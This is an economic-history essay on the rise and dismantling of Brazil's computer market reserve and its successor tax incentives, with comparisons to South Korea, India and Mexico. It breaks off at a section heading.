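The American threat to penalise Brazilian goods over the computer dispute did damage even though it never took effect. The United States planned to choose $105 million of goods from a published list of products that had earned Brazil more than $700 million in 1986, about a tenth of its exports to the American market. SUNS's *Brazil Seeks "Consultations" with U.S. in GATT* (1987) reports Brazil's complaint that the list was already disrupting trade because American importers could not know which products would be penalised.

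Embraer, the state-owned aircraft maker, said customers had suspended orders. American shoe buyers also held back, and the USITC found that orders for shoes and small aircraft resumed once the threat receded in June 1988. Exporters who had nothing to do with computers now had a reason to oppose the reserve, as did manufacturers that needed computer-controlled equipment and users who complained about prices.

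The policy's supporters were also losing confidence in it. From mid-1986, specialist publications that had promoted the reserve began to question whether it was working. They interviewed officials and industrialists who still supported the policy but feared it was enriching the makers of IBM clones without producing much Brazilian technology.

Colonel Edison Dytz's change of mind was the most striking. He had helped write the 1984 law and had militantly defended the reserve as head of SEI. After leaving the agency he started a computer consulting firm, and in early 1987 he began to criticise the policy harshly, including his own part in it. He argued that Brazilians had learned how to make speeches about informatics and mobilise Congress, but not how to build a lasting industry behind the protection. Dytz now had a business interest in the question, but he objected that the reserve was failing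 at its own goal, which was a different argument from the American one.

The MS-DOS decision turned these doubts into a conflict of interests among Brazilian firms. The six firms that SEI refused belonged to the protected industry, but they wanted the foreign product because their customers did, while Scopus needed SEI to refuse them. Cobra had a similar conflict with companies that preferred licensed Unix to its own SOX. Each time SEI protected one Brazilian design, it raised costs or reduced sales for other Brazilian manufacturers, so the industry could no longer unite behind the policy.

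### A government short of money

The government had promised to support research as well as close the market, but it could afford less research support each year. Inflation rose from 59% in 1986 to 396% in 1987 and 934% in 1988, when the economy did not grow. Brazil owed $115 billion abroad, and in February 1987 it stopped paying interest on $67 billion of commercial debt.

The attempt to sell Cobra in 1988 resulted from this shortage. The national development bank, BNDES, could not pay its staff in 1987 until it sold a textile factory, according to its president at the time. Cobra had been waiting since March 1988 for capital that BNDES would not release until somebody decided how to privatise the company. A sale would raise cash and relieve the bank of a company that needed more money.

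Cobra's employees lobbied against the sale, but they may not have been the ones who stopped it. Marques, Cobra's president at the time, told Cukierman in a 2024 interview, 36 years later, that he had flown to Brasília and asked General Ivan de Souza Mendes, head of the national intelligence service (SNI), to halt the sale. By the time he landed back in Rio de Janeiro, he said, BNDES had suspended it. A newspaper report from August 1988 confirms that BNDES lost control of the sale to the science ministry, but not that the general was responsible.

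If Marques is right, a general saved the reserve's leading company three years after military rule ended. Civilian ministers were divided. In September 1988 the industry minister, Roberto Cardoso Alves, said publicly that the informatics law was close to its death throes, while the science minister, Ralph Biasi, defended Cobra's technology.

The army's support was no longer reliable either. In 1989 its minister, Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, proposed protecting SOX only in sales to the state and letting everyone else buy Unix. Jorge Monteiro Fernandes, an air force colonel who advised Cobra's management, objected in a note to General Mendes. He argued that the government could not ask Brazilians to make sacrifices for technological autonomy and then let companies buy their technology abroad, and that the policy had never been meant to create middlemen. His reasoning was sound, but much of the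 industry that the reserve had produced consisted of such middlemen.

### Collor's opening and the law of 1991

Brazil had begun to loosen its import rules before Collor took office. Sarney's government announced a more open industrial policy in May 1988. That July it cut the highest tariff from 105% to 85%, and in November it temporarily halved the list of 2,400 prohibited imports. USITC doubted that these changes would have much effect, because the new tariffs had many exceptions and nearly all imports still needed a licence.

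Collor went much further. He took office on 15 March 1990 and ended most of the remaining import prohibitions, though separate controls on computers remained for the time being. His government also abolished the SNI that day, which had protected the reserve since 1979. In June he promised a law on drug patents, which Sarney's government had refused to discuss.

For computers, Collor also had to deal with the 1984 law. Its import controls would lapse in October 1992 unless Congress renewed them, but its limits on foreign-owned factories had no end date. USTR had warned in 1986 that the investment restrictions could outlast the trade restrictions. If Congress had done nothing, Brazilians could have imported an American microcomputer in 1993, but its maker would still have needed permission to build one in São Paulo.

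Law 8.248, of 23 October 1991, dropped the rule that only national firms could make the reserved products, loosened the definition of a national company, and offered tax incentives instead of excluding foreign firms. Congress let the import controls run until 29 October 1992, exactly eight years after the first law.

Cukierman concludes from this reversal that the 1984 law was stillborn. That seems too strong, since SEI enforced the law against IBM, Microsoft and Brazilian licensees for years. "Stillborn" better describes the consensus behind the law, which had formed in four months and did not survive a change of government.

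### Why buyers stopped buying

Brazilian manufacturers began to lose customers before Congress changed the law. Revenue at Brazilian-owned informatics firms fell by about a tenth in 1990. Once Collor made his intentions clear, anyone who bought a Brazilian computer risked seeing a better and cheaper one on sale within a year or two.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a Brazilian machine costs $4,000 and a buyer expects to import an equivalent for $2,500 in twelve months. Waiting saves $1,500, or $125 a month. A bank that would save $1,000 a month by automating a branch should buy immediately. A shopkeeper who would save $80 a month should wait, and so should a company that only wants to replace a working computer.

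Buyers also had to consider whether the manufacturer would survive. If it failed, a company that owned an IBM clone could move its programs to another brand, but the owner of a Brazilian-designed minicomputer might be left with no source of repairs, parts or new software. As enforcement weakened, buying a smuggled computer became a less risky way to avoid the wait.

The 1990 figures cannot show how much of the fall came from customers waiting to buy. Collor's first anti-inflation plan froze most of the money in Brazilian bank accounts, so many customers could not have bought a computer at any price. The overvalued currency of 1989 also exaggerated the drop. But customers would have had a reason to wait even in a healthy economy. Defenders of infant-industry protection usually worry that firms will not believe in the deadline, but Brazilian manufacturers lost sales they needed to prepare for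 foreign competition because their customers did believe in it.

### Which explanation fits the dates

American pressure does not seem to have ended the reserve, because Brazil kept the ownership rule even when the threat was strongest, between the finding of October 1986 and the postponement of June 1988. Brazil did make concessions in that period, and their timing leaves little doubt that the deadlines produced them, but they concerned procedures and software. The ownership rule outlasted the American investigation by two years.

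Marzinotto Junior (2024), in *Geopolítica, Industria Digital y Soberanía Nacional*, nevertheless argues that the United States used sanctions to undermine a competing industry in its sphere of influence and damaged Brazil's technological autonomy. The 1986 memorandum partly supports him, since it shows that officials were more worried about the example Brazil was setting than about the companies' immediate losses. But sanctions over informatics never took effect. On imports, the Americans mainly asked Brazil to let the controls expire on schedule, and they were not demanding immediate abolition.

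The title of Bastos's (1994) study of the bargaining, *Winning the Battle to Lose the War*, suggests a subtler version of the argument. On this view, Brazil conceded little during the dispute, but the memory of the conflict later strengthened the groups that wanted an open market. The suspended orders for aircraft and shoes make this plausible. Exporters learned that they could lose their largest foreign customer if Brazil protected its computer industry, and they still knew this after the United States closed the case.

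Seward, who traces the politics of the policy, finds that in early 1985 the reserve had a secure legal basis and the backing of the incoming civilian government. Five years later, very little of that backing was left. The documents show the reserve's defenders giving up before the government did, from the doubts in the specialist press in 1986 to the army minister's proposal in 1989, as we would expect if the reserve fell because Brazilians stopped supporting it.

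Yet lost support does not explain why the reserve ended in 1990. Economic nationalists could still win important votes in October 1988, when the new constitution gave special benefits to Brazilian-owned companies. Two months earlier, they had blocked the privatization of Cobra. The coalition was too divided to improve the reserve, but it could still stop a hesitant president from abolishing it.

The general opening of the economy is the explanation that best fits the date. If it was the cause, computers should have lost protection along with other goods, soon after a president committed to opening the market to imports took office, and that is roughly what happened. It fits the details less well, because computers opened later than most products. The 1984 law protected them separately, and the import controls ended on the day that law had set.

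Collor's election therefore probably decided when the policy broke down, while the earlier loss of support explains why so few people fought to save it. American pressure contributed mainly by giving exporters a reason to want the policy ended. In December 1989 Collor narrowly defeated Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, one of the members of Congress whom Cobra's employees had lobbied the year before. Under Lula, the import controls would still have come up for renewal in 1992, but the ban on foreign-owned factories would have stayed in force until somebody repealed it.

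## What changed after the market opened

The opening of the market is a rough before-and-after test of the reserve. If the reserve had kept computers expensive, prices should have fallen faster once it began to break up in 1990. If Brazilian manufacturers had learned to compete, many should have survived.

The test is rough because the Brazilian economy was also changing at the time. According to Tigre and Botelho, the economy stagnated in 1991 and shrank by 1.1% in 1992. Inflation exceeded 2,000% in both 1993 and 1994. The Real Plan of 1994 then tied a new currency, the real, to the dollar, and inflation fell to 6% by 1997. Brazilian prices had kept rising for a while after the exchange rate stopped moving, so the real was overvalued and imports were artificially cheap until a devaluation in January 1999. Personal computers were also getting cheaper worldwide.

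### Prices

Luzio and Greenstein calculate that the dollar price of a Brazilian microcomputer with unchanged specifications fell 4.6% a quarter until early 1990 and 15% a quarter from then until mid-1992. They attribute the change to Collor's election. But in their other price series, which uses inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency, the decline accelerated much less, from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter.

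Part of the difference comes from errors in the dollar index. The regression's last coefficient is −1.892, which means that prices in mid-1992 were about 15% of their 1984 level (e^(−1.892) is about 0.15), but the published index lists them as 7%. Recalculating the index from the coefficients brings the two series much closer together after 1990.

| Series | Fall per quarter, late 1984 to early 1990 | Fall per quarter, early 1990 to mid-1992 |
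|---|---|---|
| Dollars, as published | 4.6% | 15.0% |
| Dollars, recalculated | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Brazilian currency after inflation | 6.6% | 9.4% |

The exchange rate explains the gap that remains before 1990. Suppose, with invented figures, that prices in general double, a computer's price rises 60%, and the government lets the dollar rise only 70%. The computer is then 20% cheaper after adjusting for inflation but only 6% cheaper in dollars. Something like this happened in the late 1980s, when the government repeatedly froze the official rate. From 1990 to July 1992, the currency lost value slightly faster than prices rose, so the dollar series no longer understated the fall in computer prices.

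The inflation-adjusted series is therefore the better guide. It shows prices falling about 24% a year before 1990 and 33% a year afterwards. American prices fell about 30% a year from 1989 to 1992, so Brazilian prices went from falling more slowly than American prices to falling slightly faster.

The timing suggests that manufacturers were reacting to the threat of imports. Prices fell 28% during 1990, not much faster than before, and then 58% during 1991, when computer imports still needed permission. Manufacturers had to attract customers who were waiting for foreign machines, and the economy was stagnant. They also dropped their least efficient models, which lowers the average price even if no remaining machine gets cheaper.

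No comparable index covers the later years. Tigre and Botelho report that PC prices halved between 1992 and 1996, but they do not say whether the figure adjusts for quality. Near the end of the decade, making a computer in Brazil still cost about 30% more than in Asia. Employee benefits could double the wage bill, duties and sales taxes added to the cost of parts, and customs could take 20 days to clear a shipment. These costs outlasted the reserve, so some of the high prices of the 1980s probably came from the general cost of manufacturing in Brazil rather than from the reserve.

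### What became of the firms

Most Brazilian-owned hardware makers closed, sold out to foreign companies, or turned to distribution and services. Cobra's share of the computer market fell from 4.6% in 1986 to less than 1% in 1997. Hewlett-Packard had been a minority shareholder in Edisa, one of the winners of the 1977 competition, for years before buying it in 1996 (Zylberberg, 2016, *Redefining Brazil's Role in Information and Communication Technology Global Value Chains*). Compaq and Acer entered through joint ventures. Luzio and Greenstein write that many engineers lost their jobs and that those who stayed became sales representatives for such ventures.

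The multinationals that had done well under the reserve lost ground too. IBM's share fell from 34% to 20% and Unisys's from 10% to 6%, because customers were replacing mainframes with PCs. In the PC market, Compaq led in 1997 with only 10% of the 1.28 million machines sold. Local brands had about two-thirds, but more than half of those machines were smuggled or came from small workshops that assembled smuggled parts. So smuggling continued even without the policy that people had blamed for it, presumably because it still avoided taxes.

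Itautec, SID and Procomp lasted longer than the rest. All three made systems for banks, which needed equipment and software fitted to their own branches and to Brazilian banking rules. A foreign company could undercut them on a standard PC more easily than it could replace a custom bank system. Itautec and SID also belonged to large business groups that could finance them through bad years. Itautec raised its share of the computer market from 5.2% to 6.3% and ranked second among PC makers. The end of high inflation removed one of the banks' reasons to automate, but they kept buying and spent $2.06 billion on information technology in 1998.

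These firms eventually lost their independence. The American cash-machine maker Diebold bought Procomp in 1999, and the Sharp group, which had owned SID, collapsed in the early 2000s. In 2013 Itautec agreed to sell control of its banking-equipment business to Oki of Japan and stopped making PCs. The firms lasted seven to twenty-one years after the reserve ended, longer than most of the industry, but none became the lasting national computer maker that CAPRE's engineers wanted.

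Later Brazilian successes relied on similar local advantages. Ribeiro, Prochnik and DeNegri interviewed eight leading companies for *Productivity and Growth in the Brazilian Informatics Industry* (2010). Bematech sold receipt printers with separate software for restaurants, hotels and shops, and other firms made time clocks that handled Brazil's complicated labour laws. Positivo became the country's largest PC maker by selling through retail chains that served poorer families, after the government cut taxes on cheap computers in 2005. The interviewed firms bought their complex parts from Taiwan and China. None needed a closed market to succeed, although all said that government policy had helped them grow.

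### Jobs and trade

Tigre and Botelho list job losses among the main drawbacks of opening the market. Employment in the information technology industry fell from 129,615 people in 1988 to 100,100 in 1998, although sales more than doubled. They note that productivity was rising everywhere, but also that foreign companies keep research at home. American computer makers employed seven people per $1 million of sales in the United States and only two in their subsidiaries abroad.

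The dates raise a problem for this account. Ribeiro and colleagues cite government figures that put the industry's employment at about 100,000 in 1990. If the figures are comparable, almost the entire loss came before Congress changed the law. At least two-thirds of the jobs in 1990 were in data processing, which companies later automated. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that employment in making computers and peripherals rose from about 5,000 in 1990 to more than 25,000 in 2005. That increase may be exaggerated, because the two numbers come from different official sources and the 1990 figure looks low beside the 17,591 graduates Evans counted in Brazilian-owned informatics firms in 1989. Even so, the industry's total employment is a poor measure of what happened in the factories.

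Brazil's trade deficit in electronics grew from just under $1 billion in 1992 to about $6.5 billion in 1997, but computers accounted for only about a sixth of the increase.

| Deficit ($bn) | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.36 | 1.23 |
| Telecommunications | 0.26 | 2.45 |
| Components | 0.43 | 2.14 |
| Consumer electronics | −0.10 (surplus) | 0.64 |

Some of the imported components went into computers, so the computer industry's true share was larger. Brazilian component makers had charged several times world prices under the reserve, and many closed when their customers could buy abroad. The component industry's revenue fell from $1.6 billion in 1990 to $1.3 billion in 1998, while demand for electronics grew fast. But the overvalued real would have drawn in imports under any policy that allowed them.

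Exports were weak both before and after the market opened, at 7.9% of the industry's sales in 1986 and about 4% of its output in 1997. IBM and Unisys had done most of the earlier exporting, under a rule that required foreign companies to balance their trade, so the protected firms had not lost many foreign customers. Exports fell when the rule ended and demand for mainframes declined.

### The spread of computers

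Users gained from the opening, although their gain is hard to separate from the effects of the Real Plan. Brazil's information technology market grew from $7.1 billion in 1991 to $15 billion in 1997, at about 11% a year until 1994 and 15% a year afterwards. Tigre and Botelho attribute the faster growth to stable prices, which let companies work out whether a computer would pay for itself and let shops sell to households on credit.

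By 1998, six years after the last import controls lapsed, Brazil had 6.8 million PCs, or 4.2 for every 100 people. Argentina, a richer country, had 4.5 per 100 and Mexico had 3.7, while developed countries averaged 22. Brazil had about as many PCs as one would expect from its income. It had 8,429 per billion dollars of national income, slightly below the average of 8,753 for developing countries. Those two figures come from Tigre and Botelho's own table, which does not support their claim that computer use was high for Brazil's level of development.

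### Did the engineers' skills last?

Defenders of the reserve can accept most of these results and still argue, as Tigre and Botelho do, that it left Brazil with skilled people. Tigre and Botelho cite the rapid spread of the internet, as well as electronic voting and online tax filing, which they call original Brazilian innovations. The number of internet hosts, or connected computers, rose from 800 in 1995 to 77,148 in 1997, as many as six other large Latin American countries had together. An electronic voting system designed in Brazil recorded 35% of the votes in the 1998 presidential election, by their figures, and nearly two million taxpayers filed over the internet in 1999.

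The dates and the skills fit, but the paper does not track any engineers between jobs or compare Brazil with a country that had trained its engineers in an open market. Brazil's lead in internet hosts is modest evidence. It had 37% of Latin America's PC market, so it should have had more hosts than any neighbour, though perhaps not as many as six of them combined. The government also funded the network directly, spending $20 million in 1997 alone.

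The other examples can each be explained without the reserve. The finance ministry's Serpro, which was already designing its own tax-return system in the 1970s, would have needed engineers whatever happened to the minicomputer market. Tigre and Botelho also credit the telephone company's research centre, which depended on Telebrás's revenue and orders. Voting machines are more directly linked to the reserve, because Procomp made those used in 1998, but the foreign-owned Unisys had made the first ones two years earlier.

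The best evidence that skills lasted comes from banking, where the same firms kept serving the same customers. By 1998, home and internet banking reached 2.1 million people and 338,000 companies. In other fields, the claim that skills lasted is plausible but untested. Some of the training also benefited other countries, since American companies recruited engineers in Brazil, then transferred them abroad. Tigre and Botelho hope these engineers might return with experience, as many Taiwanese engineers did.

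### Tax relief in place of the reserve

Brazil continued to support its computer makers after 1992. Law 8.248 of 1991, which ended the reserve, also offered them relief from the IPI, a federal tax on manufactured goods. The relief took effect in 1993 and was open to foreign-owned companies, with two main conditions. A company had to spend 5% of its revenue from the products covered on research and development, including 2% through universities, research institutes or official programmes. It also had to carry out a specified list of manufacturing steps in Brazil, known as the "basic productive process".

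The IPI on computers was usually 15%. Suppose a company sells a machine for R$1,000 before tax. With full relief, it saves R$150 in tax and must spend R$50 on research. The remaining R$100 can cover the extra cost of assembly in Brazil, reduce the price or add to profit. The total relief therefore grows with every machine sold in Brazil, whether or not its design is new, but it doesn't help with exports.

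Three ministries had to approve each project. By 2016 officials had written more than 3,000 productive-process rules, which Zylberberg finds too detailed to keep up with the technology and too numerous to monitor. The rule for notebooks required manufacturers to obtain 90% of their motherboards, the main circuit boards, under the local rules by 2014, and set separate quotas for batteries, memory and wireless parts. Companies met such rules with chargers and moulded plastic, while importing the complex chips or having them packaged locally. The quotas also attracted foreign component makers, which pushed out some of the Brazilian suppliers the quotas were supposed to help.

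One manager told Ribeiro and colleagues that his company could not qualify because the rule required workers to weld the main parts in Brazil, and his automated machine needed no welding. Officials had included the welding requirement to create jobs.

The tax relief was supposed to last seven years, as a bridge from the reserve to open competition. When it expired in October 1999, the government prolonged it with a series of temporary measures, and Congress extended it in 2001, 2004 and 2014. Regional politics help to explain why it survived. Factories in the Amazon's Manaus free trade zone have similar tax advantages, so manufacturers in the southeast would have had good reason to move there if theirs had expired. The relief proved hard to withdraw, as critics of infant-industry protection predict, although its beneficiaries included the multinationals that the reserve had kept out.

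### The WTO case and the 2019 reform

The European Union challenged the tax relief at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2013, along with Brazilian programmes for cars and exporters (USTR, *Certain Measures Concerning Taxation and Charges (EU, Japan)*). Japan brought a parallel case. In August 2017 a WTO panel ruled against several of the programmes, including the one for information technology (Raja, 2017, *Brazil's measures on taxation and charges held WTO-illegal*). The basic objection was that Brazil taxed domestically made computers less than identical imported ones.

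Brazil appealed and won on some points. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the tax treatment broke the rules, but it rejected parts of the panel's reasoning on subsidies. Tojo (2019), in *Brazil*, identifies two such parts: the tests for whether a government has given up revenue it was owed and whether a tax break depends on the use of domestic goods. A government could still require a company to carry out certain steps in the country, but not to use a part that had qualified as Brazilian-made under another productive-process rule.

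Brazil agreed with Japan to change the measures by the end of 2019, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. The resulting law, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.969* (2019), kept the research requirement and the productive-process rule but changed how companies receive the support. Since April 2020 they have paid the IPI and received a credit to use against other federal taxes. The minimum research spending fell from 5% to 4%. MCTIC's *A Nova Lei de TIC e sua regulamentação* (2020) says the government gives up the same amount of revenue as before, so the reform mainly changed the legal form of the support.

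The end date for the support remained unsettled. The 2019 law originally ended the credit on 31 December 2029. An amendment, *Lei nº 14.968* (2024), removed that date and required an evaluation every five years from 2029. O Tempo's *Governo habilita empresa para crédito financeiro em inovação tecnológica* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government was still approving a company for the credit only until December 2029. Two months later, industry representatives asked Congress to overturn a presidential veto so that the incentives could run until 2073.

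### Innovation or assembly

Companies' reported research spending rose under the new law, from 3.6% of sales in 1991 to 4.8% in 1997, slightly above the figures for Taiwanese and South Korean computer makers. But companies needed to show 5% to get a tax break, which gave them a reason to label as much as possible as research. Nearly half of the money went into developing systems and software, often to adapt foreign designs for Brazilian customers. Tigre and Botelho quote the Brazilian economists José Cassiolato and Margarida Baptista, who found that firms had broken up their research teams and were contracting with foreign technology suppliers instead.

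Seven of the eight companies that Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed said the tax relief helped make the industry competitive, and some said the industry would not survive without it. However, these were the sector's successful companies, and they were being asked about their own tax break. They were less enthusiastic about the link with universities, which they did not consider a useful source of technology.

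The same study's statistical analysis covers the whole industry from 1996 to 2005. Productivity more than doubled, but the tax relief had no significant effect on it. Firms that received the relief were less productive on average, but the difference disappeared once the study adjusted for their other characteristics. Firms that used imported inputs were more productive even after these adjustments. This suggests that the market opening contributed more to the improvement than the tax relief did, although better-run firms may also be more likely to import.

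Other researchers have asked whether the law led companies to do research they would not otherwise have done. *Uma avaliação da Lei de Informática* (2018) finds that public money did not replace private research spending, but produced additional research in only one of the three periods studied.

*Avaliação de impacto da Lei de Informática* (Queiroz Filho, Araújo and Nogueira, 2022) matched companies that joined the scheme between 2006 and 2017 with similar companies that did not, and compared how the two groups changed. It used the number of scientific and technical staff as a measure of research effort. In one version of the comparison, companies in the scheme had increased their technical staff by about 28% more than the others after three years. But their total workforce had grown by about 44% more, so the increase in technical staff did not reflect a shift towards research. Other versions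 found no significant increase in technical staff.

The paper concludes that the relief mostly helped companies gain market share in assembly, at a high price. It cost the government R$5.7 billion in 2018, or about R$42,800 per employee of those companies. Earlier evaluations were more favourable, according to the paper, because they usually compared companies inside the scheme with companies outside it, without allowing for the fact that firms already planning to grow or do research are more likely to apply.

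Zylberberg calls the resulting industry broad but shallow. By 2016 Brazil did some work in almost every stage of electronics production, from chip design to repair, but the most valuable work in each stage was done elsewhere. Nearly all of the output was sold at home. In 2014 the country imported $2.8 billion of electronic components and exported $54 million. Zylberberg's sponsor, the industrial training service SENAI, was looking for a role for its new research institutes, and this may have influenced his recommendations more than it influenced these figures.

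Another Brazilian research subsidy had a similar effect. *R&D Subsidy and Import Substitution* (De Souza and Garber, 2025) compared firms that narrowly won funding with firms that narrowly missed it, so the winners were unlikely to have been better firms to begin with. The winners grew, but by making products that Brazil had been importing rather than by inventing new ones. That can be a worthwhile result for a poorer country, but it is not the technological autonomy that CAPRE's engineers intended.

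In November 2026, 35 years after the law, the science minister, Luciana Santos, celebrated R$37 billion of research that companies had carried out under it. That figure measures what they spent to qualify for the relief, and much of it may have gone on work they would have done anyway. A recent audit by the federal audit court found that the government still lacks adequate means of judging the policy's results, Queiroz (2026) reports in *Lei de Informática valeu a pena?*

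## Comparisons with South Korea, India and Mexico

South Korea, India and Mexico were building computer industries in the same years as Brazil, and their governments also restricted imports and foreign companies. But they restricted different things. Comparing the four countries gives some idea of which parts of Brazil's policy mattered, since we can't tell from Brazil's history alone what a different policy would have achieved.

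Brazil made more computers than South Korea in the mid-1980s, according to *Developments in the field of informatics and semiconductors in selected developing countries* (Correa, 1989), which compared several countries for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Most accounts treat South Korea as the success and Brazil as the failure, but this was not obvious at the time.

| 1986, $m | Brazil | South Korea | India | Mexico |
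|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of computers and related equipment | 1,400 | 900 | 185 | 250 (1984) |
| Trade balance in that equipment | +100 | +230 | −41 | – |
| Trade balance in chips and other active components | −76 | +1,049 | −144 | – |

High prices may account for most of Brazil's lead. Brazilian microcomputers sold for 43% above American prices in 1986, according to Luzio and Greenstein's published figures. If all of Brazil's output carried that premium, it would have been worth about $980 million at American prices, only slightly more than South Korea's. The two countries differed more clearly in trade. Multinationals, chiefly IBM, did most of Brazil's exporting, while South Korea's own firms were selling computers abroad.

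Brazil did have one advantage over South Korea, in computers larger than PCs. Evans and Paulo Tigre compared company sales and product lines in the two countries in 1989, and Evans uses their results in his book. In 1986, South Korea's output of these machines was less than half that of Brazilian-owned firms. Korean companies had concentrated on PCs and chips, which they could make in large numbers.

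### South Korea

South Korea had large electronics companies before it had a computer policy. Korean firms had been learning the business in a protected home market since 1959, when Goldstar assembled the country's first radio. In 1973 the government chose electronics as one of six industries to promote and offered cheap loans. The government dominated the financial system and expected the big business groups, or *chaebol*, to become more competitive in return for credit. By 1980 the country was exporting $415 million of televisions a year, but only $6 million of computers.

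Brazil had done nearly the reverse. In the late 1960s its military government gave import privileges to electronics factories in Manaus, in the Amazon. According to Evans, foreign goods assembled there drove established television makers in São Paulo out of business. When CAPRE looked for Brazilian computer makers a few years later, the country had no electronics company comparable to Samsung.

When Korean firms began making PCs in the early 1980s, the government issued a decree protecting them from foreign competition and bought 5,000 machines for schools. The policy resembled Brazil's reserve but closed much less of the market. In 1986 imports still supplied about three-quarters of a home market worth more than $600 million. Korean factories produced about $880 million of computers that year and exported about $707 million. Correa concludes that a country does not need an open home market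 to become competitive abroad. The Korean case supports him, but protected sales at home made up only about a fifth of the industry's output.

The two countries also had different aims for foreign technology. Brazil approved licences for a limited time and barred renewals, so that Brazilian firms would have to become independent of their suppliers. Korean firms wanted to absorb foreign designs quickly and kept forming new ties with foreign companies. In 1983 Samsung licensed memory-chip designs from Sharp of Japan and Micron of the United States, and it opened a company in California to learn chip design. By the early 1990s Samsung ranked third in the world in memory chips. Correa points out that Korean firms' own research grew alongside their licensing. The research made them better at choosing foreign designs, bargaining for them and improving the products.

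South Korea's success was more limited than its export totals suggest. Most of the computers it exported carried other companies' brand names. At the end of the 1980s, Korean work may have added as little as 10% to the value of a PC clone, and manufacturers paid 10% to 15% of their receipts in licence fees. Computer exports fell by 36% in 1990. CAPRE's engineers would probably not have called this technological autonomy, although South Korea's chip industry came closer to it.

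### India

India at first tried to build a computer industry without private or foreign firms. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and the United States cut off supplies of electronics during India's war with Pakistan in 1965. In 1966 a government committee declared that the country could make a wide variety of its own computers within ten years. The government founded the Electronics Corporation of India (ECIL) in 1967. It then created a Department of Electronics, which had to approve every new product and every increase in output.

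Many of the department's leaders came from the group of scientists behind ECIL. In 1972 a panel advised them to license a dozen other minicomputer makers, but they ignored the advice. Between 1971 and 1978 ECIL produced fewer than 100 systems and sold only four to private customers. Its hardware cost several times as much as foreign equivalents.

IBM left India in 1978 because it would not share ownership of its Indian business with local investors. It had mostly been reconditioning obsolete computers there, so India lost much less manufacturing than Brazil would have if IBM had left. At about the same time, the government eased its restrictions on private Indian firms, and new firms entered the market IBM had left. The founders of Hindustan Computers Ltd. (HCL) started with about $20,000 and launched their first computer in 1977. The government eased the rules on investment and imports further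 in 1984 and 1986, and India's computer output grew from $66 million in 1984 to $347 million in 1988.

In the late 1980s, HCL and Cobra, Brazil's state-founded computer maker, planned similar machines, built around the same standard chips and running Unix or an equivalent. HCL licensed Unix from AT&T and had its engineers write business programs for it. HCL was already selling its machines and investing the profits while Cobra was still writing its own version of Unix. Evans presents this as a difference in strategy, but it was partly because Cobra could not get a licence.

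Most of the other new Indian firms assembled imported kits. An Indian government study found that the kits cost more than imported finished computers would have, so the assembly work had negative value. Low wages were not enough to make India competitive in the simplest part of the business, because it lacked reliable suppliers, good infrastructure and managers used to mass production.

India did better in work that used its engineers. Software exports rose from $17 million in 1984 to $61 million in 1988 and passed $100 million by 1990. Much of this came from "bodyshopping", in which Indian companies sent programmers to work at a foreign customer's office. Beginning programmers earned 10% to 15% of American wages, and perhaps a fifth of those sent abroad stayed there. Protecting hardware had helped somewhat, since state companies had trained engineers and IBM's departure had pushed some users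 towards Unix. But India had not closed its computer market in order to become a software exporter.

### Mexico

Mexico began licensing imports of computer equipment in 1975 and announced a broader programme in 1981. According to James's review of several books, *Technology Policy and Technological Change*, the programme encouraged joint ventures in which the foreign partner held a minority stake, and rewarded companies for research spending, new investment and earning foreign exchange.

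IBM wanted full ownership, as it had in Brazil. After long negotiations, Mexico let it make microcomputers at a wholly owned plant in Guadalajara, and other foreign companies then got similar terms. IBM's agreement included a design centre at a Mexican polytechnic, costing more than $5 million. Mexico therefore accepted an offer much like the one CAPRE refused in 1977, but attached conditions.

Correa reports that Mexico's exports of informatics products then grew 127% a year between 1983 and 1987, or about 27-fold overall, though from a very low base. They rose from 1.6% of the value of imports to 68%. Mexico was also importing far more parts, whose share of its informatics imports rose from 9% in 1981 to 45% in 1987, so the export figures include a good deal of foreign work.

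James judges that Mexico made considerable progress at modest cost, while Brazil's industry was expensive. The contrast needs some caution because his judgment of Brazil comes from William Cline's study, which IBM paid for, and his judgment of Mexico draws partly on his own research.

*Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck, 2012) examines how well the two governments negotiated with the multinationals. Beck spent about ten months in the two countries in 1987, interviewing company directors, officials, journalists and large computer users. Both governments won real concessions. Brazil kept foreign companies out of part of its market for more than a decade, and Mexico obtained joint ventures and promises to export. But these gains were temporary, and both countries later became more dependent on foreign capital.

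That result contradicts a common theory of foreign investment, the "obsolescing bargain", which holds that a company has most power before it invests, and that the government can demand more once the company has built something it cannot move. The theory fits a mine well but not a computer factory, because the government will soon want the computer company's next machine. Beck also stresses that governments struggled to keep their policies up to date and their supporters together. He attributes the survival of a few national firms, when so many others failed, to their own strategies and abilities.

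Opening the computer market had similar effects in Brazil and Mexico. In *Economic Liberalization and the Computer Industry*, Dedrick, Kraemer and colleagues (2001) compared the two countries during the 1990s and concluded that liberalisation lowered prices and spread computers faster, but that foreign competition harmed domestic computer firms. Mexico's earlier and more flexible policy had brought in factories and exports, but it had not made Mexican-owned companies strong enough to withstand that competition.

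### Did export conditions make the difference?

The usual lesson from South Korea is that protection works if the government makes firms export in return. A good practical argument for this is that exports are much easier to check than originality, which SEI had struggled to judge in Brazilian products. Customs records show whether foreign customers are buying, and those customers have no reason to accept a poor machine for the sake of Brazilian industry.

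But export targets can fail. India adopted measures to expand software exports in 1970, but Correa reports that it had still not met its very ambitious goals fifteen years later. Exports grew after the government loosened the policy in 1986 and foreign companies such as Texas Instruments became involved. Since the government had wanted exports throughout, better access to foreign customers and technology is a more likely cause of the growth than the targets.

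Brazil also had an export condition, but only for multinationals, which had to balance their imports with exports. IBM could do this by supplying its own sales network abroad. The protected Brazilian firms would have found it much harder because Brazilian parts were expensive. To enforce an export target on them, the government would have had to cover their losses on machines sold abroad or let them import parts.

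Brazilian policy clearly pushed computer manufacturers towards local suppliers, while South Korea and Mexico let exporters buy parts abroad. Korean electronics makers bought 60% of their parts abroad in 1987. Mexico set local-content targets in 1981 but soon relaxed them to keep prices competitive and encourage exports. In Brazil, a study that Correa cites put the national content of microcomputers at 95% in 1984. That seems too high for machines built around imported processors, and the study may have counted parts rather than their value.

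Export conditions probably helped in South Korea, where firms could buy competitive parts and already knew how to sell televisions abroad. The same conditions would probably have forced many Brazilian firms to close unless the government had also changed its policy on components.

### Other explanations

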